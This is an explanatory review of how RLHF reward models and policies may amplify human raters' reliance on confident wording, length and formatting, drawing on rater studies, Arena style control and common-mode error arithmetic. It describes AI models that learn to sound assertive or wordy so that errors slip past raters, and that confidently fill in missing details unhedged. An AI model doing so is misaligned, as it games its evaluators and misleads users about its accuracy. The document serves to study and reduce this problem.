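# Confidence, fluency and formatting: what happens when human raters and AI models rely on the same surface cues

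## How a cue shared by rater and model could make errors compound

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to state as rules, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply has the right tone. A person who scores or compares AI answers is a *rater*, and a model that does the same job is an *AI judge*. Training makes the system more likely to give the kind of answer that raters favoured. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Where no automatic check exists, developers depend on the rater, and a rater's mistake looks the same in the training data as a correct judgement.

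Those mistakes follow a pattern. Raters can see that an answer is long, tidy and confidently worded much faster than they can check its claims. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people's ratings rise with an answer's length and, less steeply, with lists and headings. Raters also tend to be swayed by confident wording. Neural networks often pick up easily detected features of their training data before subtler ones. If raters and the model rely on the same feature, the model may come to make its errors in the answers where raters fail to notice them. This has to be tested, because a bias in ratings can shrink, persist or grow during training.

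### From ratings to a trained model

In the usual procedure, a language model that can already follow instructions generates two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a rater picks the better one. Developers then use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, which predicts which answer raters would prefer. In the common design that Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with a small extra component that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for each answer.

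The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, so if raters pick the confident version of an otherwise identical answer 62% of the time, the best-fitting scores put that version about 0.5 ahead, whether or not the answer is right.

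Developers then train the *policy*, the model they want to improve, which they describe by the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that it gives to possible answers. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes the standard goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

and the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same trade-off. The first term rewards high scores. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A small $\beta$ means strong *optimisation pressure*: training pushes answers hard towards a high reward-model score.

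This goal has an exact solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Under this solution, a small bias can become a large one. If the starting model produces two wordings of the same content equally often, and the confident one has its 0.5 lead in reward, training multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. The policy then produces the confident wording 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$, and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The raters preferred it 62% of the time, and the reward model in this calculation reproduced that preference exactly. This is a case of *amplification*, in which a cue has more influence on the reward model or the policy than it had on the raters.

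A simpler method, *best-of-N*, applies the same kind of pressure without retraining. The system draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If half of the draws are confident and the answers are otherwise equally good, even a tiny bonus for confidence is enough to break the tie. With four draws, the kept answer is then confident unless all four are tentative, so it is confident 94% of the time. Real answers also differ in quality, so the bonus decides only the close contests. Developers can also train the policy on the winning answers, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

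### What makes a cue cheap

A *surface cue* is a feature of an answer that is easy to notice but only loosely tied to whether the answer is right. For a human rater, noticing the cue takes less effort than checking the answer. Suppose an answer gives the year two countries signed a treaty, under a neat heading and without a "perhaps". A rater sees the heading and the lack of hedging at once, but has to consult a reference work to check the year. A rater with forty comparisons left has a reason to skip that step.

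Training can extract some cues from the input more easily than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) made this ease measurable by separating a feature's *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it, from its *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Earlier work had often mixed the two up, which made it hard to tell whether a network relied on, say, image backgrounds because they were informative or because they were easy to extract.

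To vary how easily a feature could be extracted separately from how well it predicted the label, the researchers built artificial datasets. Each example had a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature's sign matched the label 90% of the time. The shortcut's sign never matched it more often than that, and usually matched it less. The researchers multiplied each number by a strength factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and gave the network only the sum of the two results. Raising the shortcut's strength factor therefore made it easier to extract but no better at predicting the label. After training each network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on 900 combinations of the two numbers, including many in which the numbers had opposite signs, and compared its decisions with those of the statistically best classifier.

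When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they could rely on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. In one such setting, the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature but right only 85% of the time, and the bias grew as the networks got deeper. Purely linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias. Similarly, an image network that Hermann and colleagues trained to classify birds in photographs relied on the background more than its predictive value warranted. The network's accuracy on birds against misleading backgrounds improved when they shrank the background or removed its colour.

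In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) offer a mechanism for why networks learn some features before others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on others. It splits what the network has to learn into patterns, each with an eigenvalue, $\lambda_i$. In very wide networks, the part of pattern $i$ still unlearned after training time $t$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue is learned in a tenth of the time. For linear networks on clustered data, they proved that the features of the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. For example, if 95% of the water birds in a dataset appear in front of water, the network learns the water background early.

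Learning a shortcut early would matter little if the core feature caught up later. Their second result is that it does not fully catch up. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the weight that the finished network gives to cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m}{s^2 + \pi_k m^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m$ the distance of its centre from the origin and $s^2$ the spread of examples within clusters. With $m = 3$ and $s^2 = 1$, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.27 and one holding 5% gets 0.10. Cut the spread to 0.01 and both get about 0.33. So the lasting advantage of the majority feature depends on the examples within a cluster varying, as real examples do. Here the two analyses part company. Hermann and colleagues derived that linear networks have no availability bias, using an approximation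 in which examples of the same class barely vary. Lim and colleagues regard that kind of assumption as risky, and without it they find shortcuts in linear networks too, though these arise from lopsided numbers of examples and not from a feature's strength.

The proofs in these two analyses concern linear or very shallow networks, and the experiments on realistic data used images, but a fair amount of work on text indicates that reward models take shortcuts too. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, start from the observation that reward models trained on answer pairs often exploit superficial cues. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, measured how much this can reduce accuracy. They trained a reward model on a public preference dataset and tested it on pairs of one better and one worse answer. It picked the better answer 87.6% of the time when that answer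 was also longer or more heavily formatted, and 70.6% of the time when the styles matched. When style favoured the worse answer, it was right only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than chance.

However, a cue that is easy for a person to use may not be easy for a network. People classify solid objects by shape, whereas image networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection rely mainly on texture. A *shared cue* is an easy-to-use cue that both the rater and the trained model rely on, so establishing that a cue is shared requires examining the model as well as the raters.

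### Three claims that need separate evidence

The idea that errors compound combines three claims:

1. Raters miss more errors when a cheap cue is present.
2. A model trained on their labels copies that mistake or exaggerates it.
3. Optimising against the labels produces more of the cue, so that raters miss still more.

Testing the first claim requires a *gold label*, the best available record of whether an answer is correct, made independently of the ratings being tested. Without one, researchers can show that raters prefer long answers, but not that this preference leads them to rate answers wrongly.

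If the first claim is true, the labels contain a systematic error. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect a model to fit that error: when feedback errs in a regular way, a simple but undesirable heuristic can explain a large share of the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that disturbances common to many raters could pass into a model's behaviour, though it presents this as a plausible path, not a measured effect. But the labels also contain many correct judgements about content, and a model might learn mostly from those or have trouble extracting the cue that misled the raters.

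With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, Bradley–Terry fitting recovers the raters' choice probabilities, provided their choices follow the formula. The model would then copy the raters' reliance on a cue without exaggerating it. If a reward model relies on a cue more than the raters did, there must be another cause, perhaps limited data or a tendency to favour readily available features. Reward models do seem to exaggerate raters' preference for length. Wang and colleagues point to earlier measurements in which raters or other judges chose the longer answer in only 56–63% of pairs across open datasets, while the reward models trained on such data showed a strong correlation between length and reward.

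The step from the second claim to the third can fail too. A heavy penalty on departures from the starting model limits how much training can increase the cue, and a policy that already words everything confidently can't add more of it. The raters' bias doesn't settle even the direction of the change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows, for agreement with the user, that the direction depends on average reward gaps and can flip under strong optimisation. The last part of the claim, that raters miss still more, can also fail, because raters who see only confident answers might stop giving confidence any weight, and their miss rate would then fall.

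Raters may also have good reason to use the cue. Suppose a model hedges when it is unsure, so that 80% of its confident answers and 60% of its tentative ones are right. A rater who cannot check the answers and must choose between a confident one and a tentative one, exactly one of which is right, will be correct 73% of the time by always choosing the confident one. Hermann and colleagues allow for this in their measure of bias. When a shortcut is correlated with the core feature, the best possible classifier relies on it to some degree, so they count only reliance beyond that degree as bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) similarly assumes that reward models use several correlated features, each of which carries some signal about quality. Removing a cue from the reward entirely can therefore discard information about quality.

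However, optimisation alone can destroy that information. Suppose training teaches the imagined model to word every answer confidently and changes nothing else. If half its answers were worded confidently before, 70% of its confident answers are now right, and the rater can no longer use the wording to tell good answers from bad.

### Two checkers with the same weakness

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake when judges share a cue. Suppose that a checker misses 40% of the errors that come in confident wording and 5% of those in tentative wording, and that half of all errors are confident. The checker then misses

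$$0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 22.5\%$$

of errors. Adding a second checker with the same overall miss rate seems an obvious remedy. If the two fail independently, both miss an error in $0.225^2$, or 5.1%, of cases. But if the second checker is also misled by confident wording, the calculation has to treat the two kinds of error separately:

$$0.5 \times 0.40^2 + 0.5 \times 0.05^2 = 8.1\%$$

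Out of 1,000 errors, about 81 now get past both checkers instead of 51, and 80 of the 81 are stated confidently. These are *common-mode errors*, which all judges of an answer make together, so averaging their scores does not remove them.

The underlying result comes from software engineering research on how much safety is gained by writing several versions of a program separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that versions developed independently fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, showed that the chance of two versions both failing is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across inputs. In the example, the square is 5.1% and the variance is 3.1%, which add up to the 8.1% before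 rounding. Two checkers' errors will be correlated if the same answers are hard for both, even if the checkers have never met or learned from each other. A related variance term limits what larger panels of judges can achieve.

Now suppose that optimisation has the effect the third claim predicts, until every error is confidently worded. A single checker then misses 40% of errors, and two checkers who share the cue both miss $0.40^2$, or 16%, about twice as many as before. All errors are now equally hard to catch, so the variance in difficulty is zero and the two checkers' misses are statistically independent, but much more frequent. Anyone who monitored only the correlation between the checkers' mistakes would wrongly conclude that the panel had improved.

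How much a second checker helps therefore depends on where it is weak as well as how often it is wrong. Popov and Littlewood also show that when two versions come from deliberately different methods, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. The table applies this to three possible second checkers, each missing 22.5% of errors at the start.

| Second checker | Both miss, half of errors confident | Both miss, all errors confident |
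|---|---|---|
| Misses 40% of confident and 5% of tentative errors | 8.1% | 16% |
| Misses 22.5% of errors, whatever the wording | 5.1% | 9% |
| Misses 5% of confident and 40% of tentative errors | 2% | 2% |

If the second claim is right, a reward model trained on the first checker's labels belongs in the top row. Choosing a different kind of second judge is part of designing a *feedback protocol*, the rules for who rates, what they see, what question they answer and how their answers are combined.

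AI systems performing tasks also fail together in this way, and to a much greater degree. In an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The effect also appeared when neither agent saw the other's output, so mistakes passed from one agent to the next cannot fully explain it. Using models from different vendors weakened the association but did not remove it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found that program versions written by AI agents do not fail independently.

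None of these agents was rating answers, and shared failures do not have to come from a surface cue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same mathematics to a model that writes software and another that checks it. In that setting, the extra flaws get through when the checker tends to miss errors in the same situations where the writer tends to make them. Difficulty alone can cause this, because a hard question may produce both a wrong answer and a failure to notice that it is wrong, however the answer is worded. To show that the cue caused the failure, an experiment has to change an answer's wording or layout while keeping its content the same.

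## Confident and fluent wording: what human raters miss

A rater may favour a confident wrong answer because they missed the error, or because they noticed it and preferred the answer anyway. The label is the same in both cases, but evidence or extra time can help a rater who missed the error and does little for one who noticed it. Only missed errors support the claim that surface cues hide mistakes from raters.

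### Crowdworkers and assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had different people score answers and look for errors. The language models they used, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are far weaker than those of 2026, so the models' error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The way people judged the answers still matters.

To find out what an overall score captures, one study asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to score 900 texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, and the study used a regression to estimate how much each kind lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations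 of what the user had written lowered it much less.

The small weight given to factual errors could mean that people don't much mind them or that they don't notice them. Two findings suggest that people had trouble noticing them. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind. And when the researchers showed an answer next to the wrong prompt, people marked it as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how they marked errors.

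In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the outputs by starting each prompt with an instruction, hidden from raters, to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other hidden instructions asked for simple or complex language. The models produced 1,500 outputs, and crowdworkers supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group scored overall quality, another marked errors and a third rated the style. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

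| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Authors marked a factual error | Crowd rate as a share of the authors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Tentative | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

If the authors' sample was typical and every error the crowd marked was real, the last column gives the share of errors that the crowd caught. Any false alarms would make the true share lower. So although crowdworkers were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, they caught at most about one in eleven factual errors in assertive answers, and perhaps more than half of those in tentative ones.

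Part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers combined the raters' verdicts. In the first experiment they used the most common verdict among four people for each output, and in the second they used a similar procedure. An error that only one person spotted could therefore go uncounted. But this applies to answers in every tone, so it doesn't explain why the shortfall was so much larger for assertive ones.

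A weakness of the comparison is that the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. The tentative instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining tentative answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Errors of inconsistency with the user's request are a useful cross-check because their true rate varied less. The authors found them in 14.6% of tentative answers and 19.3% of assertive ones, but crowdworkers marked them less often in assertive answers (2.6%) than in tentative ones (8.5%).

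The authors also acted as the experts and knew what they expected to find. Their sample was small too. If they divided the 300 examples evenly, each style had about 60, and they found factual errors in roughly 6 tentative and 14 assertive answers. The 95% ranges for the true error rates are then about 6–25% and 15–37%. Even if the true rates were 25% and 15%, the values least favourable to their hypothesis, the crowd would have caught at most 28% of errors in tentative answers and 15% in assertive ones. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

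Complex language did not hide factual errors in the same way. The authors found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, while the crowd marked them at nearly the same rate in both. If anything, complexity was a weak sign of accuracy that the crowd failed to use. Complexity did seem to hide repetition, which the authors found in 15.2% of complex answers and the crowd in 3.2%.

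Quality scores correlated strongly with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and somewhat less with complexity (0.53). Different people rated quality and style, so one person's mood can't explain the link. But the style question asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good answer ought to persuade, so we would expect some correlation. The hidden instructions are better evidence about cause, because answers written to sound assertive scored slightly higher than the baseline and answers written to sound tentative scored lowest.

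Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human feedback makes models sound more assertive. At a given quality score, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive at the same quality, so assertiveness and quality can vary separately. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in much besides their use of RLHF.

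### Same answer, different wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came closer to changing the wording alone. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was correct. In the experiments that varied the wording, the AI wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Without an explanation, the whole reply was a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", so the versions differed only in the certainty they expressed.

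People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident, for all three AI models and both kinds of question. The researchers had balanced the versions across questions, so the confident wording raised trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

Length had a similar effect. People trusted answers with long explanations (typically 64–115 words) more than answers with short ones (24–34 words), and they trusted answers with no explanation least. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the extra words helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used the AUC, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

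So these cues made people more lenient without making them noticeably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When raters score answers one at a time, leniency alone lets more errors through. When they compare two answers, the leniency cancels out if both answers carry the cue equally. If only one answer sounds confident, the cue favours that answer whether or not it is right. Replacing the rater with an AI judge may not solve this, since an assertive tone can sway AI judges too.

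The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than their default explanations were. The probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the explanations managed about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' reliability better. They didn't answer the multiple-choice questions any more accurately, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. A rater only needs to recognise a doubtful answer, so wording that matches the model's confidence could help raters more than it helped these participants.

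A more recent experiment measured missed errors directly. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges from a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece to an AI, which picks one and places it on a board the person cannot see. Participants decided whether to accept the placement. When they read the AI's original message, they accepted 78% of wrong placements, and their AUC was exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

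The researchers then kept the placements the same but added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, plus an expression of doubt whenever the placement was wrong. People accepted fewer wrong placements (36%) but still accepted 74% of correct ones. Messages with and without doubt were almost equally long, so length doesn't explain the effect of the doubt.

This was a best case, since the researchers knew which placements were wrong and put the hedges there. In another condition, they based the hedges on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance. People deferred to these hedges too, without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Because readers respond to expressed doubt even when it is misplaced, training a model to hedge more often would not by itself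 help raters find errors.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports high reliance on confident wording in every language studied, though the rates differed significantly. Fluent language and the way an answer cites sources can also make it look trustworthy. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), both could hide factual errors from human evaluators.

### Why easy reading can feel like truth

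Psychologists partly explain this by *processing fluency*, or how easy information feels to take in. People seem to treat ease as a sign that a claim is familiar, and familiarity as a sign that it is true. This habit can be reasonable, since people may well meet the one true version of a fact more often than any one of its many possible false versions.

*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), the classic experiment, varied only the colour of the text. Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read, such as blue, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier-to-read ones true significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation.

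Later results with colour contrast have been inconsistent. Some experiments produced effects of more than one standard deviation. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect in two online studies, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. When they combined their data with published studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

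The evidence for repetition is stronger. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the difference was 0.37 of a standard deviation. If ratings follow bell curves, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time. Fluency is the leading explanation, but some researchers think repetition works by strengthening links between concepts in memory. Ye and colleagues also suggest that asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first see it may weaken the effect, so raters whose task is to look for errors may be less susceptible.

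None of these experiments used AI answers, and being easy to read is different from sounding confident. In the crowdworker experiment, complex answers tended to get higher quality scores, which is hard to explain if people simply reward easy reading. Confident wording may instead sway readers because people often hedge when they are unsure, so readers learn to take the absence of a hedge as a sign of knowledge.

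People can unlearn what they have learned about such cues. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes work by Unkelbach, who first found that people more often judged statements true when they were high-contrast and so easier to read. He then trained people on statements where the easy-to-read ones tended to be false, and their preference reversed. Feedback on past judgements might similarly teach raters to stop trusting a confident tone.

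### Choosing an answer known to be false

Better detection would not help if people choose falsehoods knowingly. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested whether people do this in four experiments with 300 participants in total. In two of the experiments, 151 participants chose between a ChatGPT reply that admitted it might not know about a recent event and one that confidently gave false information. The instructions told them that one of the replies was false, but they still chose the false one 69% of the time.

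In one of these two experiments, participants also had to say whether a sentence from the exchange they had chosen was true, and those who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds. Of those who chose the falsehood, 85% answered correctly, so ignorance can't explain most of the choices. The check barely changed the preference, which was 69.6% without it and 68.3% with it. The participants who faced the check rated the importance of accurate information at 4.8 out of 5 when asked about their principles.

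The remaining two experiments compared a reply with its true and false statements visibly marked to the same reply unmarked. People preferred the unmarked version 60% of the time, and some said it looked neater. The preference disappeared when they had to answer a question about the reply's truth afterwards; they then chose the unmarked version 51% of the time.

This research has some weaknesses. Participants earned $0.50 for about three minutes spent choosing between replies to questions they hadn't asked. Each made five choices, which the statistical tests treated as independent. For the experiment without the check, the paper's breakdown by gender shows a majority for the honest reply, which contradicts its main text. The labels were probably swapped, and the other experiment gave almost the same result.

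The falsehood also gave an answer, while the honest reply gave none, so the two differed in more than tone. The raters' choices may therefore reflect a dislike of non-answers more than a preference for confidence. That would fit Hosking and colleagues' finding that refusals lowered quality scores far more than factual errors did. Either way, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fitted these choices would score the falsehood about 0.8 higher than the admission of ignorance, so training on such labels would teach a model to guess.

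### How much the wording of newer models reveals

Confident wording is an unreliable sign of accuracy because models often don't hedge when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. They asked each question both in full and with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

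Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, ranging from 61% to 83% across models. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely". Most were plain or lightly qualified statements, so a rater who is wary of emphatic wording would still accept them. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. When a question was incomplete, the models were filling in the missing detail and rarely told the user so.

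Hedges did carry some information, since they appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If a rater drew one right and one wrong answer at random from these results, both or neither would hedge in about 70% of pairs, so hedging wouldn't help the rater choose. In the other 30%, picking the unhedged answer would be correct 72% of the time. The system prompt asked the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. Hedging might also be more or less useful than this when a rater compares two answers to the same question.

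## Length and formatting: from public votes to reward models

Length and layout are easier to study than confident wording, because a program can count the words, headings and list items in millions of answers. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, provides a large public record of which answers people choose. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Developers cite a model's rank when they launch it, so they have a commercial reason to find out what wins votes.

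### Separating length from strength

The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it gives each model a single strength, $\beta$, where a reward model gives each answer a score. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site added terms for style. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

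Each $z$ measures how much the two answers differ in one feature (length, headings, lists or bold text), and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly that feature sways voters. The regression estimates all the models' strengths and the style effects together. It divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, so 20 extra words count for much less between answers of 500 and 520 words than between answers of 20 and 40.

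Suppose a wordy model and a terse one meet 1,000 times. In 800 contests the wordy model's answer is much longer, and it wins 56% of them. In the other 200 the answers are equally long, and it wins 45%. It wins 538 contests in total, so an ordinary ranking puts it first. A regression with a length term fits both win rates by placing the wordy model 0.20 behind in strength and giving a much longer answer a bonus of 0.44, so the terse model ranks first. The regression can separate strength from length in these votes only because the difference in length varies. If the wordy model's answers were always longer by the same proportion, the regression would have to estimate the length effect from contests between other models.

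In the real votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists seems to come from the length of the answers that contain them.

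The table shows how the correction moved four models in the overall ranking of August 2024, which allows ties.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, although voters cared more about length. A model's rank depends both on what voters like and on how much the length and formatting of its answers differ from other models'.

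Style control corrects the ranking but doesn't change the votes. If a visitor chose a long wrong answer over a short correct one, that vote still counts as a win for the wrong answer, and a reward model trained on the votes will learn from it. The correction is also an average, because it applies the same length coefficient to requests for an essay and questions with a one-word answer.

Controlling for length is harder when the extra length makes an answer better. Suppose the wordy model wins its long contests because it shows the steps of a calculation and visitors find them useful. The regression would still attribute those wins to length and rank the model second. LMSYS acknowledges that worked reasoning could make an answer both longer and better, and that a regression on observed votes can't separate the two effects. The group hoped to run randomised trials for this reason.

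Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as part of the current rating model. Judging by Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it was already the default for ordinary chat by August 2025. That month the site went back to the plain formula for answers based on web search, because style affected those votes differently. The correction has also been extended to other biases that people had noticed and could measure. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases in votes from a new format, in which the site turns some ordinary chats into contests. Voters there favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies.

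### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had released a different version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on the Arena, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

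The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in these contests, with frequent emoticons. The Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had partly disclosed this in its launch announcement, which Willison also reproduces, by crediting the Arena score to "an experimental chat version".

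The episode fits part of the third claim, that optimising for people's choices produces more of the cues that win those choices. It doesn't show how much of the 30-place gap came from style. Meta may have improved the experimental version in other ways, and where many models have similar scores, a small difference in score can move a model many places. It also doesn't show that voters missed more errors, because the Arena has no gold label for its visitors' questions.

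The votes for the experimental version also remained in LMArena's released data after the controversy. *Arena-Rank*, which presents the site's ranking software, includes an example that fits the plain formula, without style control, to votes released in July 2025, and the experimental Maverick still ranks in the top ten. Anyone who trained a reward model on those votes without correcting for style would have trained it to prefer answers like the experimental Maverick's.

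A developer can tune for votes without deliberately focusing on style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the Arena for letting some companies test models privately and publish only selected scores. Testing several variants and releasing the one with the most votes is best-of-N, with the public in place of the reward model. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that announces a model on the site before release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. Companies may still test several variants anonymously, but the score of any variant they release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because of the variant's style, since the new voters probably like the same style.

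### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

Votes on ordinary answers don't show whether raters like length itself or what longer answers contain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by rewriting answers. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered every question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting should cancel out.

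Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For most features, the judges were online workers who had to explain their choice in writing. The questions about vagueness concerned language-processing research, so the authors judged those pairs themselves.

The researchers compared these verdicts with the choices of four reward models. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the version with the feature higher. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's. Equal skew does not guarantee agreement. If people and a model each chose the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, miscalibration would be 100%.

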